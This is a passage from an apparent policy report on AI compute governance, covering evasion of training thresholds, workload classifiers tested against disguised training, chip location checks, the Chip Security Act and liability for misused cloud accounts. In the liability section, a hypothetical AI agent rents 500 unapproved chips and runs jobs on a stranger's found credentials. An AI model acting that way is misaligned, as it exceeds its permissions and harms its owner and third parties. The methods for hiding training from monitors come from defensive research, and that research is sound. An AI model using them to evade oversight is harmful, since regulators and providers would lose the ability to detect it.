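| Theft of $46,000 a day, if it bought chip time | 770 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 4 days | Just over a year | Over 10 years |
| Re-rented cluster at the US licence threshold | 760 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 4 days | Just over a year | Over 10 years |
| INF Tech's chips, if each matches a B200 | 5,200 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 13 hours | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Re-rented cluster of 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

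The hypothetical thief and the tenant at the licence threshold happen to have almost the same number of chips. The thief would have to go unnoticed for a year, while the tenant would only have to keep paying its bill, about $1.5 million a month at the October price.

Few developers would spend a year on one training run, however. Chips, methods and budgets improve so quickly that a shorter run started later will overtake a very long one. Rahman uses an earlier model of this effect to estimate that, at current rates of progress, training for more than about four and a half months is not worth it. In that time, a cluster at the licence threshold would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The US rule thus limits a restricted company to fairly small models if the company uses only one cluster and is in a hurry. A developer with no better option might train for longer.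 Rahman allows up to two years for a developer in a world that has deliberately slowed AI progress, and the same cluster could pass 10^25 FLOP in that time.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months, enough to pass the European threshold several times over but not the Californian one. It is possible to rent that many chips, since 10,000 is about 0.1% of the 9 million H100-equivalents available for anyone to rent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which could leave less for everyone else.

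Reaching 10^26 FLOP easily would take a much larger operation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and a single tenant could link them all, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Megaspeed's chips were in several data centres and it had more than one tenant, so nobody could have used them quite like that. Still, re-renting is the only one of these routes by which anyone is known to have handled enough chips.

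### Splitting a run among providers

Splitting a run among providers keeps any one of them from seeing the total, but it does not reduce the compute the run needs. A developer that divides 7 million chip-hours among seven providers still has to pay for all 7 million, and has to satisfy seven sales teams.

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably learn to recognise a large training job from their billing records and basic technical data. But one-seventh of a run might look like the whole project of a medium-sized company. The provider would notice regular traffic to computers elsewhere, but many customers use more than one cloud, so this would hardly be suspicious.

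Until recently, communication between the sites was a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results over connections that carry at least 400 gigabits per second in a modern data centre. An internet connection between two providers may carry thousands of times less, so most of the chips would sit idle. Low-communication training reduces the traffic because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. The copies drift apart in the meantime, which wastes some of the work, and the waste generally grows with the number of sites.

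Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute their own computers to a shared project. A distributed run may have a hidden developer behind several accounts, but a decentralised run may have no single party in charge, in which case a regulator could not identify one responsible party even with perfect customer records. They also see benefits in decentralised projects, which could use private data without collecting it in one place and keep AI from being concentrated in a few companies.

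By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found in May 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It matched Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B after training on much less text. Progress has been fast, but Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach Europe's threshold and a two-hundredth of that needed to reach California's.

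Rahman's estimates for larger runs come from a simulation in which a developer buys its own chips and spreads them over sites too small to be covered by even the strictest proposal for registering clusters. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $3.8 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run. A determined government or company could afford the 10^25 run, even though it would cost about three times as much as training in one place.

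The larger run looks like poor value. Scattered sites have too little memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a small model for far too long. By Rahman's adjustment for this mismatch, the $3.8 billion would produce a model no better than an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $40 million in rented chip time. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when the mismatch is mild, but here it is extreme. The estimates are uncertain because the experiments behind the main efficiency figures used models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman is confident that such runs can cross the thresholds, but less confident about the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP.

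A developer that rented a few large clusters from different providers would lose less efficiency than Rahman's, because it would have fewer and larger sites to coordinate, but it would leave a contract and a payment trail with each provider. For a customer that wants to stay hidden, these records are probably a bigger problem than the lost efficiency. A provider could not treat every split run as evasion, because legitimate companies may split runs too. Rahman cites a 2025 assessment which found it feasible to connect 23 large data centres for a single run.

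*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper takes the objection seriously and says that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Mueller's argument is strong against rules that try to cover all AI but weaker against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a regulator can miss many small runs and still find most of the large ones. This holds as long as a large run in one place remains much cheaper than a split run and produces a better model. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant, since a split run still needs the chips.

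### Uses that need far less compute

Many uses of AI that worry governments would fall far below a training-run threshold. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb that Rahman also uses. Running a finished model takes about 2.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small collection of examples, for instance to teach it medical vocabulary or to remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 30 chip-hours. That costs about $80 at the October price, so one day of Brucato's theft, if it bought chips, could pay for more than 500 such jobs. Some jobs use much more data, but even a job with a thousand times as much would stay below 10^23 FLOP.

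Running a model takes even less compute per token. At a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, a tenant at the US licence threshold, with 760 chips, would still produce about 19 billion tokens a day from the same model. That is enough for a very large number of automated hacking attempts or scam messages. The tenant needs a copy of the model, but developers publish the files of many good models.

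Copying a model from its answers falls in between. The largest case Anthropic has alleged is Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, training a model of 70 billion parameters on all of them once would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the European threshold, and cost roughly $250,000. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from. Rules that count all of a model's training would include the compute used to train that starting model, but not the compute used to train the model being copied.

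A much lower threshold could cover some of these uses, though the $80 job would still be far too small to reach it. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP and monitor training runs at or above 10^22 FLOP. But a run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $19,000, so providers would have to investigate small companies and university departments as well as AI laboratories.

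### Capable models below the threshold

A threshold can also miss a powerful model when nobody has hidden anything. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

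In a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Three months earlier, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had described a gap in California's law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake.

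Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when California was writing its law. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for a rule likely to cover more of its own models, although it would probably find the paperwork easier than a smaller company would.

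The disclosure does not show how far below the threshold the models were. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the claim is only about "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, California's threshold still covers the models most likely to have the most dangerous abilities.

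The news matters more for hidden tenants than for thieves. If a developer with Anthropic's methods needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a very good model, a hidden tenant using the same methods on 10,000 H100s would need about five months. A thief using $46,000 of compute a day would still need more than five years. Neither would start with Anthropic's methods, but methods leak and other companies rediscover them.

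#### How quickly the thresholds age

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant for each year. Estimates of the speed vary widely:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms only | About 30% | Nearly 9 years |
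| Initial training of language models | About threefold | About 2 years |
| Overall, from benchmark results | About sixfold | About 15 months |

The lowest figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which treats several other kinds of progress separately, including the use of large models to teach small ones. Rahman takes the middle figure from a 2024 study. The highest comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. The lowest and highest figures may both be right, because they measure different things. A regulator should probably pay more attention to the higher figures, since learning from a large model doesn't make a small one any less capable.

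Progress may also have sped up since these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI data on its models' error in predicting a fixed sample of computer code after the first phase of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Using more compute also reduces the error, so this doesn't show that efficiency is growing seven times faster. According to Radar Digital, the models' scores on capability tests have not improved at a matching rate.

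Small projects may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A thief with a few hundred chips might therefore gain less from a new method than a tenant with 10,000.

#### Lower the threshold, or raise it?

Anthropic's advice to lower the threshold conflicts with an older worry that thresholds will soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

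Both concerns are justified. Cheaper chips bring more ordinary models over the threshold, while better algorithms let some of the best models stay below it. No single number can exclude the first set of models and include the second. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024 that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. Anthropic's proposal partly does this by applying the lower figure only to large developers, and McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

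These additions suit a law that regulates developers, who can test their own models. They are less useful to a cloud provider, which can see how many chip-hours a customer uses but not what the resulting model can do. A provider could reasonably investigate every customer whose project might reach 10^25 FLOP, since each would be spending about $19 million. If progress eventually made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP, the training would cost about $190,000, and the provider would have to investigate thousands of ordinary companies to find the dangerous project.

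## Can checks on workloads and chips work when the customer is unknown?

A provider that cannot rely on the name on an account can still measure what the chips are doing, compare its records with other providers' records, or check the chips themselves. Because these methods don't depend on the account holder's identity, they work the same way whether that identity is genuine, forged or stolen, but they also seldom reveal who the final user is.

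### What a provider can see without opening customer files

The least intrusive evidence is the customer's bill. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can work out from it the most compute the customer could have used. If that maximum is far below the threshold, the provider doesn't need to look further. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this calculation alone would clear nearly every customer.

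For the remaining customers, the provider can monitor power use, traffic between machines, and how busy each chip's processors and memory are, all without reading the customer's code. In six interviews, cloud providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data already, to understand what customers run and to improve the service.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, receives users' questions from outside, and demand varies during the day.

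Some apparent differences between training and inference, such as the precision of the numbers used, are unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer had already trained a large model with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precision. Changes in the chip's memory may be a better sign, since training keeps changing the model's parameters and inference does not. According to the report, a way to monitor this might take up to three years to develop.

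Heim and colleagues suggest using these measurements to check automatically what a large customer has declared about its work, and investigating any mismatch. To avoid investigation, a thief using the hospital's account would have to run something that looked like a hospital's work.

### How accurate is the automatic check?

Classifiers, the programs that sort jobs into types, reached about 95% accuracy in earlier studies that Heim and colleagues reviewed. But the researchers in those studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an honest customer to the government.

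In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier against disguised jobs. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier judged 30 seconds of these readings at a time. The 1,404 runs covered nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, and included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

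Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training as something else and retrained the classifier on the results, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate a new disguise, they trained the classifier without one family and then tested it on that family. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier and design a disguise to exploit its weaknesses.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
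| All jobs together | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Work other than training | 3.06% wrongly classified as training |
| Unfamiliar disguises, evader without access to the classifier | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises using several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises designed with access to the classifier | 43–87% detected |

Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and so more energy. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can spread out this energy use, or train less, but cannot avoid it. They are right, but the provider does not know how many tokens a customer has processed, and a busy chatbot can use as much energy as a small training run. The classifier therefore also needs the pattern of use over time.

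The results are encouraging for large runs, but the biggest machines tested had eight chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large jobs to be harder to hide because the chips have to exchange so much data. Their results for several chips support this, but it still needs to be tested on a full cluster. Their list of ordinary training jobs doesn't include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so this kind of training may be harder to recognise even when nobody disguises it.

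Small jobs are a bigger problem. Only one disguise evaded the classifier more than half the time. It hid a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute, and the evader had studied the classifier. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards for less than $100, so some of the jobs that are easiest to hide are ones a government would want to find.

False alarms also limit how widely a provider can use the check. Suppose 1,000 customers with large clusters say they are not training models, and ten of them are lying. If the error rates applied to whole customers, the classifier would flag about 40, including 30 honest ones. A provider could telephone all 40, but with a million small customers the same rate would produce 30,000 false alarms. Monitoring customers for weeks should remove some mistakes, but an honest job that resembles training on one day will probably resemble it every day.

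Workload classification is most useful when the work does not fit the account. It might expose a takeover of the hospital's account, but not of an account at an AI company that trains models every day. A front company or a customer using a false name could be caught if it had lied about its purpose, but it could avoid this by saying it was training a model. If a start-up sublets half its chips, the provider may notice two kinds of work without learning that they belong to two companies. If a training run is split across providers, one provider may detect its own part but cannot see the rest.

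It would not settle every question about use, either. An online shop trains its recommendation system, so knowing that its chips are training something does not show whether the exemption for recommendation systems in the US remote access rule applies.

As of late 2026, providers already have most of the data needed to classify workloads, but classifiers built to catch disguised training are still research prototypes. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a classifier would also have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and training methods. So a provider would need to retrain and retest it regularly.

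### Finding one user behind several accounts

To find a split run, providers have to recognise the separate pieces as training and then connect them. Totals alone may not help. A developer could use 10,000 H100s for three days at each of ten providers in turn. Together, the ten would supply just over 10^25 FLOP, but each would see only a tenth of that. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, since 10,000 chips is a conspicuous number even for three days.

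Somebody then has to combine the records. The simplest design is a common office, run by the government or an independent body, where every provider uses the same format to report customers whose use exceeds a certain rate. Banks already report to a similar office. If one company rented 10,000 chips from each of ten providers in turn, the office could notice and ask what the company was doing.

If the accounts are in different names, the office needs to match them on something else, such as the shared payment methods and internet addresses that helped Anthropic find groups of false accounts. It could also use the traffic between the sites of a split run, because both ends of the connection may appear in the two providers' logs.

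Providers could find some linked accounts without sharing their customer lists. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 for finding shared customers, can compare scrambled card numbers or internet addresses as easily as company names. Related methods can add up the chip-hours of the matching accounts and reveal only the total. If that total passed the threshold, the providers could open the files of those accounts alone.

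Two honest customers can share an internet address or a payment company, so a match should lead to an inquiry rather than an account closure. Sharing customer information could also harm competition, because Google and Microsoft both rent out chips and build AI models, and either would like to know when a rival is starting a large training run. Heim and colleagues expected their oversight proposals to have little effect on competition because the proposals cover only customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. But those are the customers whose plans competitors most want to know, so sending the information through an independent office seems safer than having providers exchange it directly.

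Heim and colleagues note that providers already share customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit. But pooling compute records to find split training runs is still a proposal.

Pooling is the best of these measures against splitting. It may also reveal a set of false accounts that share a payment card, or a thief using several victims' accounts from the same address. It is weak against a front company that has its own bank account and premises, and it cannot expose a subletting arrangement that leaves no trace in the providers' records.

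### Timing a chip's reply

A smuggled chip may have no provider to keep records, so the evidence has to come from the chip. A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

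Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most this far away:

4 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, and about 25 even in a straight line through a vacuum. The chip therefore cannot be in Shanghai. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is within 400 km of Singapore, so the operator of the check would need more servers to work out which country the chip is in.

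A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is. Indirect cables and busy networks add delay, so a chip that answers after 40 milliseconds could be in Shanghai or on a poor connection in Singapore. An owner can make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless somebody copies its key to another machine.

Nvidia has built such a check. Before its release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update that would estimate which country a chip is in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* said the update would come to Blackwell chips first.

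The related monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. Nvidia says customers install it themselves to track the power use, temperature and health of their chips. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it can also obtain signed evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip's configuration. The launch announcement does not mention timing signals, so it is unclear whether the released version includes the location check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has confirmed the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

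Other versions exist. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports mandatory checks, says that working prototypes run on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Nvidia's software can help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but it is voluntary, so a smuggler would not install it. If the law required every exported chip to respond to location checks, a missing response would give an inspector a reason to visit.

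A location check might have shortened the dispute over Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia's staff had to look for in data centres and warehouses. It could have located the installed chips, but not those still in their boxes. It would not have helped with INF Tech, because it would have correctly located 2,304 chips in Jakarta but not shown that the people using them were in Shanghai.

None of the five failures requires a chip to move. The check helps with one kind of front, a company that buys chips for one country and ships them to another. It does not detect a stolen account, a false identity, a hidden tenant or a split run.

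### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind compulsory for exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and in July members of Congress moved to put three China-related export measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the three under consideration.

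On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not yet done so on 5 December.

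The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether somebody had diverted a chip. The Secretary could choose among several kinds, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chip. Under the strictest kind, a chip would signal its location when it came online.

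That choice matters a great deal because a company's own statement is only as reliable as the company, and a front company would readily sign one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give an owner time to move things. The objection is sound because servers waiting in a warehouse are easy to move before a visit, although thousands of installed chips are not. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks a one-year deadline is too long and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines.

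The rule would cover chips that have already left the United States only if someone exported or transferred them again. It would therefore do little about most of the hundreds of thousands of chips that researchers believe smugglers have taken to China. It also would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or affect a Chinese company that rents chips in a country where the chips are allowed.

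### Registries, signed records and licences

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, with an update at every sale. The main difficulty would be keeping the entries accurate, not the size of the database, since governments already register far more cars than there are AI chips. Sellers and large owners already keep partial records. Because Nvidia knew what Megaspeed had bought, it could compare Megaspeed's imports with the chips Nvidia staff found. A public registry that follows chips through every resale is still a proposal.

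Such a registry could expose a front company that buys far more hardware than its business needs, or resells chips without telling anyone. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, it might have shown billions of dollars' worth of servers going to one firm in Bangkok. But it would list only the owner of a data centre, not its tenants. Subletting computing time involves no sale of chips, so it would not change the entry.

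Signed usage records would show how much work a chip had done. The chip would count its operations or hours of use and sign the total with its own key, so that a regulator could detect a changed figure. The signature matters much more when the chip's owner is hiding something than in an ordinary cloud, where the provider controls the machine and can usually trust its readings. Without it, a dishonest owner could report false figures.

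Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three protections in that situation. The owner must not be able to alter the readings inside the chip or replace them on the way to the regulator, and there must be a way to prove that the monitoring program is genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another option, confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the hardware processes data that outsiders cannot read. A customer could use it to prove a fact about a job, such as its size, without showing anyone the code.

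Nvidia already signs the evidence that a chip's configuration is intact, but its launch announcement does not describe signing usage figures. Signed usage totals that a regulator could rely on are still a proposal. They would show that a large run had taken place even if the data centre denied it, and could help detect a run that had been split up if the records linked chips that had worked together. They would not identify who ordered the run, because a thief, a front company and an honest customer would all produce the same signed total on the same chips.

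Licence-locked chips would go further than recording use. Each chip would work for a limited period, perhaps a few months, then slow down or stop unless its maker or a government signed a new licence. Reuters reported that Foster wanted regulators to write rules preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal by Petrie for offline licensing, which would put the lock in the chip's built-in software. The central requirement of the committee's version of the Chip Security Act is to detect diversion, not to disable chips, and Nvidia says its own software is not a "kill switch".

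A renewable licence is the only measure here that could affect a smuggled chip after the seller has lost track of it. It would also give American officials some power over foreign data centres that do not plan to buy more chips. But the licence would go to the chip's owner, so an owner who rented to a hidden tenant could keep renewing it until somebody discovered the arrangement by other means.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Failures it may expose | What it leaves open |
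|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Research prototypes, using data that providers often collect | Takeover, false identity or a front, if the work contradicts the stated purpose | Who ordered the work |
| Pooled records | Proposal | Splitting; groups of false or stolen accounts | Careful fronts; most resale |
| Location check | Nvidia's optional software; H100 prototypes; Alphabet's internal tracking | A front that sends chips to another country | Everyone who uses the chip remotely |
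| Chip registry | Proposal; sellers and owners keep partial records | A front that buys or resells chips | Tenants and their customers |
| Signed usage records | Signed integrity checks are on sale; signed usage totals are a proposal | Splitting, if the records link the chips | Who ordered the work |
| Renewable licence | Proposal | None without other evidence | Who is using a licensed chip |

### Security, cost and trust

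Each added function gives attackers a new target. If somebody extracts a chip's secret key, another machine can answer a location check in its place. Licences are more dangerous, because a failed location check need not interrupt anyone's work, while whoever controls the key that signs licences could stop thousands of chips at once, including those in hospitals. A maker could reduce this risk by issuing long licences and slowing chips down before stopping them, but this would also give smugglers more time to use the chips.

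In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains of a "Catch-22", because trade associations want proof that the checks work worldwide before anyone has to deploy them. A trial on one year's exports to a few countries would address both sides' concerns better than more debate.

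The software may be cheap. Chips already report their temperature and power use, and Rahman and Tajdari found that reading these figures did not measurably slow the work. An alternative that collects more detailed readings makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which no provider would accept. The larger expense is probably staff to investigate chips that do not respond and customers whose work looks suspicious.

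Surveillance is a more serious concern for usage records than for location. Records of when a company trains, and on how many chips, are commercially valuable, while the country where it trains is not much of a secret. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code or data, but physical signals can still reveal a lot. In one experiment they cite, researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a power cable. Readings taken once a second are much coarser, but a provider should probably still keep the detailed readings itself and send a regulator only the result, and only for customers near a threshold.

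Foreign trust has already begun to fall. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer over possible security risks in its H20 chips and referred to American proposals to track chips. Nvidia had not installed any compulsory tracker, so the proposals alone caused suspicion. Buyers in friendly countries may have similar doubts about a chip that reports to an American company, and stronger doubts about one that needs American permission to keep running.

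Nvidia's answer is to make its software optional and publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines, so that anyone can see what it collects. That suits a voluntary service, but it would not reassure a government that objects to being checked at all. Other buyers, such as a Malaysian data centre, might accept a chip that reports which country it is in if that made it easier to get the export licence such chips now need.

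## Who should answer when the account holder did not direct the use?

Even a good technical check may show only that somebody has misused an account. The law still has to decide who pays for the compute and who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. Three examples show how much depends on the rule:

- A thief with a hospital's stolen credentials runs $300,000 worth of AI jobs over a weekend.
- A reseller rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and passes them on without asking who the customer is. The customer is a Beijing laboratory, so the rental needed a US licence.
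- A software company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to speed up some tests. The agent rents 500 chips that nobody approved. It then finds a stranger's credentials online and runs more jobs at the stranger's expense.

The table gives the likely result under five rules, which a government could combine.

| Rule | Hospital | Reseller | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
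| Strict liability of the account holder | Pays everything | Answers for the laboratory's use | Pays for the 500 chips; the stranger pays for the rest |
| Negligence, with a safe harbour | Pays little if it took basic care and reported quickly | Liable, because asking was easy | Liable if it gave the agent too much freedom |
| Reseller duties | No effect | Liable for the missing customer record | No effect |
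| Liability of a provider that ignored warnings | Provider bears the loss after the first clear sign | Operator shares the blame if it saw signs of resale | Provider bears part of the loss if the order was plainly abnormal |
| Criminal liability for fronting | None | Only if it hid the laboratory deliberately | None |

### Strict liability of the account holder

Strict liability makes a party responsible whether or not it did anything wrong. Cloud contracts already make the hospital strictly liable to its provider. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to investigate how the thief got in, and it gives customers a reason to guard their credentials and not to lend their accounts.

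Disputes between Google and its customers show where the rule works badly. When the Mexican developers asked for relief from an $82,314 bill that they said would bankrupt them, Google pointed to its "Shared Responsibility Model", according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, used two-factor login, separate keys for each project and a budget of about $7. He still received a bill of more than $18,000 because he had forgotten a key in a published project (Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*).

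In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, a customer named Danan says he followed Google's advice in exposing his Google Maps key. Websites commonly include such keys in their public code, but somebody used his for Google's AI models. While Danan searched for the source of the charges, another $5,000 appeared in five minutes. The total reached $10,138, despite the spending caps he said he had set. Google found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund, then reimbursed him and another customer after The Register published their stories.

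A refund shouldn't depend on finding a journalist. Google could have prevented Danan's loss more easily than he could, by not letting a public Maps key give access to a paid AI service. Davies was better placed than Google to prevent his own loss, at least at the start, because only he knew what was in his project.

The argument for strict liability is stronger in the other two examples. The reseller chose its customer. The software company chose to run the agent, set its permissions and expected to profit from its work.

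Making account holders strictly liable for regulatory penalties, as well as for the bill, could make theft harder to investigate. If a regulator could fine a hospital because a thief had trained a model on its account, the hospital would have a reason to close the account quietly and delete the logs.

### Negligence and a safe harbour

Under a negligence rule, the hospital would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers could argue for years about what counts as reasonable, so a legislature might add a safe harbour, specifying in advance what customers must do to limit their liability.

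Payment law has the best-known example. The US rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, Regulation E, sets limits that depend on how quickly the customer reports a problem (eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*):

- Someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50.
- Someone who takes longer owes at most $500.
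- Someone who ignores an unauthorised transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can owe the full amount of later transfers, if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented them.

Under the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a customer's negligence cannot raise these limits. A customer who wrote their PIN on the card has the same protection as one who memorised it. Regulation E is therefore mainly a rule about reporting. It encourages customers to report theft, and it gives banks, which bear most of the loss, a reason to detect it early. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that the bank also investigates whether the transfer was unauthorised. A cloud provider that investigated its own customers' claims would have an interest in the result, so a cloud rule would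 need some form of appeal.

Regulation E does not protect businesses. For their transfers, American states follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss from a forged payment order. The bank bears the loss instead if the company proves that the thief did not get in through the company's own people or systems. A similar rule for cloud accounts might protect Railway's customers, whose keys a thief took from their host, better than it would protect a company that had published its own key.

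A cloud safe harbour would need much shorter deadlines than a bank's. Some Google customers lost over $100,000 in a day, so a deadline of two business days could cost the provider $200,000. The law might require the customer to report the theft within a few hours of an alert and limit the customer's share of the loss to a month's normal spending. The Mexican company would then have owed $180. Google would have lost less than the remaining $82,000 if the chips had otherwise been idle, but an intermediary such as OpenRouter probably has to pay the AI companies in full for stolen use.

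The regulator should not treat the hospital as the developer of any model a thief trains on its account. In return, the hospital should have to preserve its logs and hand them over.

The main danger is that a front company could abuse the safe harbour. If investigators find a hidden tenant on its account, it can claim that someone stole its credentials. A customer that reports a theft only after somebody else has raised questions should therefore lose the protection, unless its logs support the claim.

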